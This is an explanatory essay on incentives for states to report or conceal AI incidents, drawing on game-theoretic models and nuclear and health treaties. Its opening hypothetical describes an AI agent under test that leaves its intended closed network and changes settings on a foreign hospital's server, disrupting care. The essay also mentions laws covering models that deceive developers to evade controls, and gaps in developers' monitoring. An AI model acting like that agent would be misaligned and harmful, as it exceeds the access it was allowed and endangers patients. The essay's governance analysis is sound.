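# Reporting AI Incidents Between States: Incentives to Notify and to Conceal

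## What reporting an AI incident to another state involves

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. Sometimes the harm occurs in one country and the company that runs the system is in another. The government of the affected country then needs to know what the system is, what it did, and whether it is still doing it, but only people abroad have those facts. The facts reach the government through a chain of people, any of whom can pass them on or withhold them. States wrote rules decades ago for reporting nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks to each other, but they have barely begun to write them for AI incidents.

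### From the developer to the affected state

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A is testing an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps in a long task and uses tools such as a web browser. The company means to keep the agent inside a closed test network, but a set-up mistake leaves a route to the internet. While searching for data that would help it finish its task, the agent enters the network of a hospital in state B. It changes settings on a server there, and the laboratory system goes down.

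The company's engineers find the outside connection in their logs the next morning. They know which model it was, what instructions it had and how to switch it off. They can also check whether other copies have done the same. They probably do not know that the address belongs to a hospital, or that doctors there have been working without blood results since midnight. They want to stop the agent and repair the test. They fear lawsuits, a regulator's order to halt work, and rivals who might learn from the details.

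The hospital's staff know about the damage but not its cause. They will first suspect ransomware, and they have no particular reason to think of an AI agent. They want their systems back. They are afraid for their patients, and perhaps also of what an inquiry would find about their own security.

State B's cyber-security agency traces the intrusion to addresses in state A. It wants technical details, such as which accounts the agent used and whether to expect further intrusions, and it has to consider that state A may have done this on purpose. That suspicion gives A's government a good reason to notify B quickly. But A's government doesn't know about the intrusion until the company tells it, and it then worries that an admission could bring claims for compensation or a ban on its companies' products, and that the technical details could reveal how capable its best systems are.

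Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a similar example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American broadcaster VOA had interviewed him and other experts about the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

The gap between what the company knows and what the hospital knows is common too. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* gives the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a case in which the developer sees the danger first but is unlikely to see any of the harm that follows. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build products on the model hold other evidence, so no single party sees all of it. It also cites an analysis of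 generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a developer with good monitoring may still hear of an incident from a customer.

### The terms

The *first holder* is the party that learns of an incident before anyone else. In AI this is usually the developer, but Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and investigative journalists detected them. *Independent detection* means discovery by someone other than the party that would have to report. If the hospital's own technicians worked out that an AI agent had been in their network, the company could no longer keep the intrusion secret by staying silent.

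A *report* is a message about an incident from a developer to a government, or from an operator to a shared reporting system. A *notification* is a message from one state to another or to an international body. In the hospital case, the company reports to state A, and state A notifies state B. An agreement between the two states to notify each other therefore does little if the company has no duty, or no wish, to report to state A.

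A *containment report* is an urgent message sent so that others can limit harm still under way. In this case, it would give the addresses the agent used and the accounts it took over, and it would be sent within hours, while the causes were still unclear. A *learning report* is a later, fuller account of the causes, sent so that others can avoid a similar incident. In this case, it would cover how the test network ended up with a way out.

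A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Had the engineers cut the agent off at the hospital's login page, that would have been one. Whether a near miss belongs under the heading of "incident" at all is a matter on which the main definitions disagree. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), keep the word for events that lead to actual harm. They count four sorts:

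- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, covers both harm and near harm. Legislators have split in a similar way. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has happened, while California's law SB 53 also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

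These choices matter because they affect the *threshold*, the test an event must meet before a duty to report or notify applies. A single word can decide whether an event meets the OECD paper's definition of a *serious* AI incident. One branch of that definition covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The hospital has its laboratory running again after two days, so a company that would rather not report can argue that the disruption was not irreversible. The case then depends on whether a patient came to serious harm in the meantime, which the company is badly placed to know.

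### Coordination problems and collaboration problems

A warning can fail to arrive because nobody knew whom to call or because somebody decided not to call. These two failures need very different remedies. The political scientist Arthur Stein drew the general distinction in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), which asks why self-interested states, with no authority above them, ever bind themselves to common rules. The article is not about incident reporting, but the distinction applies readily to it.

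In a *coordination problem*, all parties want to act alike, and once they set a common rule, none gains by breaking it. Suppose that states A and B both want to warn each other and only need to agree on a channel. A wants its cyber-security agency to talk directly to B's, while B wants everything to go through the foreign ministries. If each insists on its preferred channel, warnings will go to an office where nobody is watching for them. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

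| Choosing a common channel | B uses the technical line | B uses the diplomatic line |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the technical line** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses the diplomatic line** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The two may bargain for a long time over which line to use, and Stein accepts that bargaining gets harder the more their preferences diverge. Once they agree, though, neither has a reason to switch. If both use the technical line and B switches, B's payoff drops from 2 to 0. Stein calls this arrangement self-enforcing. His examples include driving on the right and the civil aviation rule that flight control centres keep English speakers on duty so that any foreign pilot can talk to someone.

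In a *collaboration problem*, all parties gain from a common rule, but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply. Suppose the channel now exists and each state knows of an incident at one of its own companies that threatens the other state. Each state starts with 2 points, gains 2 if it receives a warning, and loses 1 if it gives one. The lost point represents the *reporting penalty*, which is the harm that others' reactions cause to a party that notifies, such as trade bans, lawsuits or lost reputation.

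| Disclosing or concealing | B discloses | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A conceals** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B discloses, A gets 3 points by disclosing and 4 by concealing. If B conceals, A gets 1 by disclosing and 2 by concealing. A therefore does better by concealing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both conceal and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both disclosed. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. A better hotline does not solve this problem, because each state has a reason to conceal even when it can easily reach the other.

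Negotiators' priorities therefore depend on which kind of problem reporting is. If it is a coordination problem, they need an agreed format, shared definitions and a contact point staffed around the clock, and the arrangement should then be largely self-enforcing. If it is a collaboration problem, they need ways to detect concealment, reward disclosure and penalize states that do not disclose. According to Stein, a collaboration regime must specify what counts as cheating, and each party must be confident of detecting it immediately. He is thinking of arms control and its verification procedures.

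The second table shows how detection can change a state's choice. Suppose that others discover half of all concealed incidents, and that a state caught concealing one loses 3 points, a *concealment penalty* on top of its losses from the incident itself. The penalty then averages 1.5 points per concealed incident, while concealing saves only 1, so disclosure becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. Formal models of the decision to notify use the same elements in more detail.

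Under Stein's definition, states' concern for their reputation does not make a reporting rule self-enforcing. A regime is self-enforcing only if breaking it harms the violator immediately, and the harm comes from the breach itself, not from how others respond. A state that stays silent about the hospital suffers only if someone finds out and reacts. On his terms, then, a reporting duty that rests on reputation is a collaboration regime and needs the same mechanisms as other collaboration regimes.

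States also break rules differently in coordination and collaboration problems. A state unhappy with a coordination rule has nothing to gain from breaking it in secret, so it will complain or openly use the other channel, hoping everyone else will switch. Secret breaches are characteristic of collaboration problems. Past failures to notify would therefore support the coordination diagnosis if they were mostly misdirected faxes and quarrels over formats, and count against it if they were mostly cover-ups.

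Neither table covers every incident. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against scholars' habit of treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of international cooperation, and some incidents involve no dilemma. If state A cannot shut the agent down without the hospital's help, it will report the incident out of self-interest. Repeated dealings may also weaken the dilemma, because a state that hides an incident this year can expect the other state to hide one next year. Stein doubts that this helps much between states, where the stakes are high and neither side can count on dealing with the other indefinitely.

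The second table also assumes symmetry, with each state having something to tell the other, and this assumption is more awkward for AI. A few countries host the companies that build the most capable systems. A state without such companies would like to receive warnings but has few to offer in exchange. Stein predicts that no regime arises where one party already gets its favourite outcome by acting alone, however aggrieved the other party is. Two states that both host leading developers are better placed than most pairs to strike a bargain.

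Practitioners have already raised both kinds of problem. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, lists among its main points inconsistent definitions of incidents and the difficulty of giving anyone an incentive to disclose them. Experts could settle the definitions in a few meetings. The incentive problem is harder, and it arises twice, because the company in state A must choose whether to disclose or conceal an incident before its government does.

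### The usual comparisons

Writers on AI incidents draw on two precedents because in both, harm crosses borders quickly, information is first available where the harm starts, and states have accepted a binding duty to notify others. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (the 1986 Convention), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It obliges a state to "forthwith notify" the Agency and the countries that a release of radioactive material does or may physically affect, and to keep a contact point available at all times. It covers accidents at private facilities under the state's jurisdiction, which makes it an attractive model for a technology in private hands. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties, a few of them international organisations. The other precedent is the International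 Health Regulations (IHR), the World Health Organization's binding rules on reporting outbreaks, which governments rewrote after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no comparable multilateral duty to report AI incidents. Some laws require developers to report incidents to a government, but that is only the first step toward notifying another state. The OECD's 2025 *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident in a way that other countries can use. It is non-binding and, in Stein's terms, a coordination device. The American–Chinese channel is bilateral and still unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying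 each other.

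## Models of when a state notifies and when it conceals

A government that learns of an AI incident at one of its companies has to weigh how other states will react if it tells them against the chance that they find out anyway. Economists have modelled the same choice for disease outbreaks. The choice mainly involves comparing four quantities.

### One state and one incident

Suppose that a state knows of an incident and no other state does yet. Its decision depends on:

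- *a*, the help it gains by notifying, such as foreign engineers' assistance in shutting down an agent;
- *s*, the reporting penalty;
- *q*, the chance of independent detection;
- *p*, the concealment penalty, which comes on top of *s*.

A state that notifies gets a − s. A state that conceals pays nothing if the secret holds and s + p if it doesn't, so on average it gets −q(s + p). It therefore notifies if

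a − s ≥ −q(s + p), that is, if q ≥ (s − a) / (s + p).

The fraction on the right is a cut-off. The state notifies if it thinks its chance of being found out is at least that high. With s = 10, a = 2 and p = 5, the cut-off is 8/15, or about 0.53, so the state notifies only if it thinks detection is at least slightly more likely than not. These numbers are illustrative points on an arbitrary scale, as are all the payoffs and probabilities in the worked examples that follow. The table shows how the cut-off moves when one quantity changes and the others stay fixed.

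| Change | Cut-off for q |
|---|---|
| None (s = 10, a = 2, p = 5) | 0.53 |
| Concealment penalty up by 5 | 0.40 |
| Reporting penalty down by 5 | 0.30 |
| Help up by 5 | 0.20 |
| No concealment penalty at all | 0.80 |
| Help up by 10, to 12 | below 0 |

Adding five points of help does more to encourage notification than changing either penalty by five points. This holds for any values at which the state would be reluctant to notify. The state is certain to receive the help if it notifies, but it faces the concealment penalty only if someone catches it. Cutting the reporting penalty reduces what the state loses by notifying, but it also reduces what the state loses if caught, which cancels part of the effect.

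In the last row, help is worth 12 and the penalty is 10, so the state notifies even if it is sure that nobody would ever find out. The states then only have to agree on a channel, which is what Stein called a coordination problem. An AI agent that has spread to foreign servers its developer can't reach might be such a case. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), systems for reporting to a government are likely to work better for risks that reporters themselves want someone to monitor, or when a safe harbour shields reporters from some of the legal consequences of coming forward.

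The condition does not include the harm that other states suffer. If detection is impossible, notifying leaves the state 8 points worse off, so it conceals. It does so even if a warning would save the other states 20 points and leave the two sides 12 points better off in total. If the warning would save them 2,000 points, the cut-off is still 8/15. The collaboration problem arises because the state that gives the warning bears the loss while other states get the benefit.

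Foreign harm can still influence the decision indirectly. An incident that causes great damage abroad is harder to hide, which raises q, but it also provokes a stronger reaction, which raises s. A higher q encourages the state to notify while a higher s discourages it, so there is no general reason to expect states to be more forthcoming about the incidents that matter most to their neighbours.

### Repeated dealings

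States that will need each other's warnings again have a further reason to be honest. Suppose two states agree to notify each other, and each has an incident with probability r in any period. Notifying leaves a state worse off than concealing by c = s − a − q(s + p). With the numbers above and q = 0.2, c is 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. A warning is worth e = 20 to the state that receives it. If one state catches the other concealing, the agreement ends for good.

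In an average period, each state gains e with chance r and pays c with chance r, so the arrangement is worth r(e − c) to it. To add up future periods, let δ be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. A weight of 1 would mean that it cares equally about both. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ and so on comes to δ/(1 − δ). A state that hides an incident saves c today and loses the future value of the arrangement with chance q, so honesty holds if

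c ≤ q · [δ/(1 − δ)] · r(e − c).

If each state has an incident in one period out of ten (r = 0.1), the condition becomes 5 ≤ 0.3 · δ/(1 − δ), which requires δ of about 0.94. If incidents come every other period (r = 0.5), a δ of 0.77 is enough. Reciprocity is weaker when incidents are rare because the other state may have nothing to report for a long time, so a state that conceals has little to lose.

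| Lowest δ at which honesty holds | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| q = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| q = 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Doubling the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.4 encourages notification slightly more than making incidents five times as frequent. This is because a higher chance of detection reduces the net loss from notifying and also makes concealment more likely to end the arrangement.

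Even if a period is a year, a δ of 0.94 may be hard to reach, because δ depends on the chance that the relationship breaks down for unrelated reasons as well as on how much a government values future payoffs. A government that gives next year's payoffs a weight of 0.97 and sees a 3 percent chance each year that a trade war or an election ends the arrangement has a δ of only about 0.94. Stein doubted that repetition helps much between states, partly because of this uncertainty.

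Incidents also vary in size, and large ones are the hardest to get states to report. Suppose the two states have ordinary incidents every other period, so a δ of 0.77 is enough to keep them notifying, and then one of them has an incident with a reporting penalty of 40. Its net loss from notifying is now 40 − 2 − 9 = 29, and it needs a δ of about 0.95 to notify. Two states with a δ of 0.85 could exchange warnings about minor incidents for years and appear to trust each other, but the arrangement would fail at the first serious incident.

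The threat to end the arrangement may not be believable either. A state that catches its partner concealing would lose the partner's future warnings by ending the arrangement, so it has a reason to forgive. A partner that expects forgiveness has less reason to be honest. A temporary suspension would be easier to carry out, but it takes away fewer of the partner's future benefits, so deterring concealment requires a higher δ.

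### Penalties based on suspicion

In the condition so far, other states react only to a notification or a discovery. In practice they can also react to a suspicion, which changes the result. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) treats the choice to notify or conceal as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others draw conclusions from what it does. A working-paper version, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), sets out the moves. The players are a government, its trading partners and the World Health Organization (WHO).

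1. The government decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks.
2. An outbreak happens or it doesn't, and the government alone sees a test result, which may be wrong.
3. If the result is positive, the government decides whether to report it. It can prove a positive result. It can't prove a negative one, because negative results are easy to fake.
4. After a report, the WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions. If there is no report, no help comes, but the partners may still impose some sanctions out of fear.
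5. The outbreak dies down or becomes an epidemic. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely.

Without fear-based sanctions, the government reports a positive test if the value of the resulting help is at least the cost of the resulting sanctions. This is the notification condition with q = 0, because the basic game has no independent detection.

Trading partners have good reason to sanction a country even when it reports no outbreak, because the test may have missed one or the government may be hiding one. Malani and Laxminarayan call these measures preemptive sanctions. One of their examples is Vietnam's 2005 ban on poultry from 16 countries before those countries had any animal outbreaks. Such sanctions encourage reporting, because a government that already faces them while silent loses only the difference between the sanctions after a report and the sanctions without one.

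This effect also lowers the cut-off in the notification condition. If a silent state already bears a suspicion penalty of 4 points, which the larger penalties replace once the incident becomes known, the cut-off becomes (10 − 2 − 4)/(15 − 4) = 4/11, or about 0.36 instead of 0.53. For example, if some countries already keep a state's AI products out of their hospitals because they suspect unreported failures, its government has less of a market to protect by hiding the next failure.

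Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that limits on sanctions, especially preemptive ones, would not help. This result is narrower than it may appear, because lower sanctions after a report would still make reporting more attractive, and preemptive sanctions fall on countries with nothing to hide as well as on those concealing something. The poultry bans show that governments impose preemptive sanctions, but do not show that anyone reported more as a result. Some evidence supports the broader premise that governments respond to incentives. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) found that reporting of meningitis fell and rose with the consequences of reporting it.

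### Why better detection may not help

Malani and Laxminarayan found that better tests may not lead to more known outbreaks. When partners know that a government's tests are good, they take a positive report more seriously and impose heavier sanctions. They also find silence more reassuring and relax their preemptive sanctions. Both changes weaken the government's incentive to report.

In an example with invented numbers, the chance of an outbreak is 30 percent. The weaker test catches 60 percent of outbreaks and correctly clears 80 percent of outbreak-free cases, while the better one catches 90 percent and clears 95 percent. Partners impose sanctions of 20 points times the chance that there is an outbreak, and medical help is worth 16 points times the same chance. In the table, the partners assume that the government reports every positive result.

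| | Weaker test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outbreak after a positive result | 56% | 89% |
| Chance of an outbreak after a negative result | 18% | 4% |
| Sanctions after a report | 11.3 | 17.7 |
| Sanctions without a report | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Extra sanctions caused by reporting | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Value of the help | 9.0 | 14.2 |

With the weaker test, the government reports because the help it receives outweighs the extra sanctions. With the better test, the help is no longer enough, so the government stops reporting. Its partners then suspect silence again and raise the sanctions on it, which brings some reporting back. In equilibrium, the government hides about 43 percent of its positive results, and other countries hear of 51 percent of outbreaks, compared with 60 percent under the weaker test.

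Malani and Laxminarayan claim only that better tests may reduce reporting, since such tests also make help more useful and spare governments some false alarms. The result depends heavily on what the partners know about the tests. In an earlier draft, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) assumed that partners could not observe how good a country's tests were, so sanctions did not change when the tests improved, and better tests increased reporting. For AI incidents, this suggests some caution about publicly certifying how well a country monitors its developers, unless something else, such as an audit, makes the findings hard to conceal.

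Rumours work differently from tests because the government doesn't control them. If a rumour of an outbreak spreads and the government says nothing, partners increase their preemptive sanctions, so the government has less to lose by reporting. More accurate rumours strengthen this pressure. Malani and Laxminarayan therefore expect informal surveillance, such as following press reports and online discussion, to discourage disclosure less than better testing does. In the 2007 version they say they cannot confirm this quantitatively, because more accurate rumours might also raise the sanctions that follow a report.

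The drafts also disagree on whether false rumours are harmful. According to the 2006 draft, 31 of the 40 rumours that the WHO identified in about five weeks of early 2004 were false, and this may have been beneficial, because governments under false suspicion have a reason to let WHO inspectors in. Malani and Laxminarayan (2009), in *Incentives for Surveillance of Infections Disease Outbreaks*, instead stress that informal surveillance can correct official errors, including false alarms. In the AI case, security researchers and journalists would provide the informal surveillance. Their findings raise q if conclusive and the suspicion penalty if not.

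### The choice not to look

A government can also avoid the dilemma by not looking for outbreaks. In the 2007 version, the value of looking for outbreaks depends on the value of reporting them, so a government spends more on looking if it would gain more by reporting, and nothing if it would never report. That last result comes from the assumption that only the WHO can control an outbreak. A government with its own doctors would want to know about outbreaks even if it told nobody, and an AI developer that can switch off a faulty system has a similar reason to monitor it.

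Subsidies for disease surveillance may achieve little. In the 2006 draft, an unconditional subsidy replaces the government's own surveillance spending dollar for dollar, unless the subsidy exceeds the government's whole surveillance budget. A subsidy that gives the WHO direct access to the results can produce more reports, but a government that would have preferred silence then has a motive to cut its own spending. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2009) adds that countries invest less in surveillance for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because early discovery is less useful in both cases. It also suggests making sanctions proportional to the size of the outbreak when it is reported, to reward governments that find and report it early.

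Wilful ignorance also weakens the concealment penalty, because others can hardly punish a state for hiding what it didn't know. If a state that never looked loses only s when others discover the incident, its average loss is qs, and it prefers looking and notifying to ignorance only if q ≥ (s − a)/s. With the original numbers, this cut-off is 0.8, whatever the value of p. Even a treaty that multiplied the penalty for concealment by ten would not change it. To lower the cut-off, the treaty would also need to penalize a failure to monitor.

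The concealment penalty may be hard to impose even on a state that did know. In the 2006 draft, the WHO can establish that a government hid an outbreak only after the outbreak has become an epidemic. By then the country has lost so much that further sanctions hardly matter, and other governments may find it politically impossible to impose them. The draft discusses promising development aid in advance and withdrawing it from countries that conceal, but describes this as very expensive and open to the same moral objection as other sanctions, since the aid would be cut off during an epidemic.

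The argument is weaker for AI incidents that do most of their damage abroad. The state that hid the incident may still have a healthy economy and plenty of trade to lose, and its victims are unlikely to feel sorry for it. But if it hosts developers whose systems those victims use every day, punishing it will be expensive for them too.

### What others can conclude from silence

In separate articles in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the well-known argument that concealment should defeat itself. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman decides what to tell a buyer about a product, and the buyer assumes that anything he holds back is unfavourable.

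Suppose other states can see that something has gone wrong at an AI company in state A, but not how serious it is. The severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. State A knows the severity and can prove it, and the others impose a penalty equal to the severity they expect. If they took silence to mean average severity, they would impose a penalty of 5. State A would then disclose any incident below 5 to avoid the larger penalty. The others understand this, so they take silence to mean a severity between 5 and 10 and impose 7.5. State A then also discloses anything below 7.5, which raises the penalty for silence again. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the others take silence to mean the worst possible case and state A has no reason to stay silent about anything milder.

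Unravelling fails if the others can't tell whether state A knows anything. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed this in 1985 for company managers who may or may not have received news. A manager with bad news says nothing and passes for one who has received no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether he is hiding a bad result or learned nothing.

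Suppose that state A knows the severity only with chance k. Silence may then be honest ignorance, in which case the expected severity is 5, and the others have to average over both possibilities. State A now discloses incidents up to a severity of

t = 10 · (1 − √(1 − k)) / k

and hides everything worse. If k is 1, t is 10 and unravelling is complete. If k is 0.9, t drops to about 7.6, so the state hides the worst 24 percent of the incidents whose severity it knows. At k = 0.5 it hides the worst 41 percent. Even a small doubt about whether it knows protects concealment, and what it conceals is always the most serious part.

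The doubt is large for AI developers. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two cases the company reported, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. A government that hears nothing from a developer, or from the developer's government, can't safely treat the silence as either an admission or good news. Rules that require developers to monitor their systems and keep logs would raise k, which would make silence more informative.

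The argument also requires parties with good news to be able to prove it. State A can show that a known incident was mild, but a state that has had no incident has nothing to show. This is why silence doesn't unravel by itself in Malani and Laxminarayan's game, where a government can't prove a negative test result and safe countries look the same as concealers.

Outside inspection could supply the missing proof. In the 2006 draft, the WHO offers to audit countries' testing and vouch for their negative results. Suppose five countries have outbreak risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Each knows its own risk, but its trading partners know only the average, 30 percent, and base preemptive sanctions on it. The three countries at or below that average therefore accept an audit. Sanctions on the other two would then be based on their average, 45 percent, so the country at 40 percent accepts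 an audit too. This leaves only the country at 50 percent, which everyone can now identify as the most dangerous.

The draft's result assumes that tests catch every outbreak. With imperfect tests, partners still have some reason to fear audited countries, and the process may stop early. The result also depends on an auditor with enough staff and money, which the WHO probably would not have, according to the draft. An auditor of AI developers may also meet resistance from companies and governments that do not want an outsider to look at their most capable systems.

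### When one state holds most of the information

The repeated game above gave both states the same chance of an incident. If state A hosts most of the leading developers, it has incidents more often than B. Suppose A has an incident in half of all periods and B in a tenth of them, with the other numbers as before. B gains 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 points per period from the arrangement, while A gets 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. Because A loses on average, it would not report honestly however patient it was.

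B can make up the difference. If both states have a δ of 0.94, a transfer of about 2.1 points per period from B is enough to keep A notifying, and B still keeps 7.4. The transfer could take the form of market access, computing sites or intelligence about threats to A's own systems. It only works if B stops it when it catches A concealing. If several states are in B's position, each might wait for another to provide the transfer.

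Other states can also treat notifying states unequally. *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models an outbreak state, the WHO and an international community made up of powerful states such as the United States and Germany. The community sends help and imposes bans in amounts that depend on its political and economic integration with the outbreak state, measured by α from 0 to 1. Once the community is sure that the outbreak is severe, help is (1 + α)/γ and bans are (1 − α)/λ, where γ and λ measure the cost of providing each. Ge assumes that bans cost less than help.

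With illustrative values of γ = 3 and λ = 1.5, a poorly connected state (α = 0.1) would receive 0.37 in help and face 0.60 in bans, so it would conceal the incident if it could. A well-connected state (α = 0.6) would receive 0.53 in help and face only 0.27 in bans, because cutting it off would also hurt the community. It would therefore report voluntarily.

The WHO in this model also observes the outbreak, and the isolated state's decision depends on whether the WHO can publish without its consent. If the WHO has too much to lose by publishing against a state's wishes, the isolated state stays silent. If the WHO can publish freely, the state expects the bans whether or not it reports, so it reports to avoid the small loss of reputation from being publicly contradicted. More information reaches the world, but the isolated state ends up with heavy bans and little help. Ge points out that the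 powerful states get a more transparent system without giving up any of their own sovereignty.

This solution seems unlikely to transfer to AI soon. It requires an international body that can detect incidents by itself, but the evidence of an AI incident is often in a private company's logs. Power may also be distributed differently. A poorly connected state in Ge's model has little leverage over the community, whereas a state with leading AI developers can have a lot, even over states it is on bad terms with.

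### What the models leave out

These models cannot forecast what a particular state will do, because nobody can look up values for s or p. They can show whether a change makes a state more likely to notify or to conceal, though some of those results depend on the models' simplifications.

Malani and Laxminarayan's game is played only once, and their 2007 version lists repeated play among the extensions to explore before drawing serious policy conclusions. The weakness of the repeated game above is that it assumes a state always knows about its own incidents. If B discovers an incident that A had honestly missed, B may wrongly end the arrangement. Forgiving such lapses would preserve the arrangement but would also give a dishonest state an excuse for concealing incidents.

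The models also treat notifying as all or nothing. A real government can notify late or understate an incident's seriousness. Delay is tempting because the government can wait to see whether the problem goes away, but a containment report loses value to others by the hour. If the reporting threshold is vague, a state caught concealing an incident can say that it judged the event too minor to report, which shrinks the concealment penalty. If the excuse removes the penalty entirely, the cut-off rises from 0.53 to 0.80.

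In most of this work everyone learns of a notification at once, but states could agree to restrict who sees it. *Scared to Share* argues that confidentiality in international bodies makes states more willing to reveal sensitive information. If a confidential notification carries a reporting penalty of 4, while public discovery still carries a penalty of 10, plus 5 for concealment, the cut-off drops to (4 − 2)/15, or about 0.13. But countries excluded from the notification get no warning, and they may be the ones in danger.

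States can also report too much. In *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, Saak and Hennessy study local agencies that ask a higher authority for resources when they suspect an outbreak. The authority can't grant every request, which may lead agencies to make their requests strategically. A channel for reporting AI incidents that offered generous technical help could also attract too many reports, leaving its experts busy with minor cases when a serious one arrives.

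The models' largest omission for AI is the developer. They assume that a government discovers incidents itself, but in AI the company usually knows first. The company faces its own version of the notification condition, with lawsuits and lost customers in place of trade bans. If companies report 70 percent of serious incidents to their government, and the government notifies other states of 70 percent of those, other states hear of only 49 percent. The two decisions also affect each other. A company that knows its government will pass a report abroad must also consider foreign bans and foreign courts, which raises its reporting penalty. A strict duty on states to notify could therefore reduce what developers tell them, unless domestic law gives developers a strong enough reason to report.

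## What the nuclear and health treaties require

The 1986 Convention and the IHR show how far states have been willing to commit in writing to warning each other. Some of their clauses change what a state considers when deciding whether to notify, such as the help it would get, the penalties or the chance of detection. Others only specify who sends what to whom.

### The 1986 Convention

The Convention is short, and governments agreed on it quickly. Its 17 articles fit on seven pages in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, its General Conference adopted the Convention at a special session on 24–26 September 1986, and it entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after the first three states had accepted it. The United Nations Treaty Series (1986) lists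 those states as Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway.

Article 1 covers six kinds of facility and activity:

- nuclear reactors, "wherever located";
- nuclear fuel cycle facilities;
- radioactive waste facilities;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and radioactive waste;
- radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and research;
- radioisotopes that power objects in space.

Privately owned facilities count too, but no article requires a state to make their operators report to it.

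Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Accidents with them fall under Article 3, which provides only that states "may notify" other nuclear accidents. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have declared that they intend to do so, but the Convention doesn't oblige them to. States accepted a duty to report accidents at their power stations but not accidents with weapons, which they were most secretive about. Governments negotiating over AI would probably want a similar exception for military systems.

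A state must give notice of a listed accident if radioactive material has been released or is likely to be, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The words "likely", "may" and "could" set a low threshold, so a state has to give warning before anything has crossed the border. The duty does not cover near misses in which the material stayed inside the building and a release is no longer likely.

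The word "significance" leaves more room for interpretation. The Convention sets no threshold for it, either in radiation dose or in quantity of material, and assigns the decision to nobody else. The state that had the accident therefore has to judge, in the middle of an emergency, whether its neighbours would have reason to worry. It may honestly conclude that the wind will disperse the cloud, but that conclusion may also suit it because it would then not have to notify anyone. The neighbours can't dispute the judgment at the time because they don't yet know about the accident.

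Once the duty applies, Article 2 requires the state to do two things. It must "forthwith notify" the Agency and the states that are or may be physically affected, and tell them what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then "promptly" send whatever it has on:

- the facility or activity involved;
- the cause, known or assumed, and how the accident is likely to develop, as far as this bears on the release across the border;
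- the amount, composition and height of the release, and how it will probably behave over time;
- the weather and the water conditions;
- the results of environmental monitoring;
- protective measures outside the site.

The required report is meant to help other states contain the effects of a release. The state must explain the cause only where that helps others predict the release, so a foreign operator of the same reactor type can't rely on the report to learn how to avoid a similar accident. The state must report "forthwith", but the treaty sets no deadline in hours, which makes it difficult to show that a state was late.

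Most of the other clauses settle procedure. The Agency keeps a list of the states' contact points and passes on the notifications it receives. The Convention gives it no power to act on a newspaper report or to demand an explanation. An affected state can ask for more information, but Article 6 requires an answer only from a state that is already providing information, so a state that has said nothing need not reply under that article.

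Only Article 8 deals with independent detection, and it covers very few countries. A party that has no nuclear activities and borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme can ask the Agency to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. The article doesn't help a country that distrusts a neighbour that has joined the Convention. This gap may be tolerable for nuclear accidents, because fallout that crosses a border can set off instruments there whatever the state of origin does. An AI treaty modelled on the Convention would have no equivalent instruments to rely on. The hospital intrusion in state B, for example, looked like ransomware.

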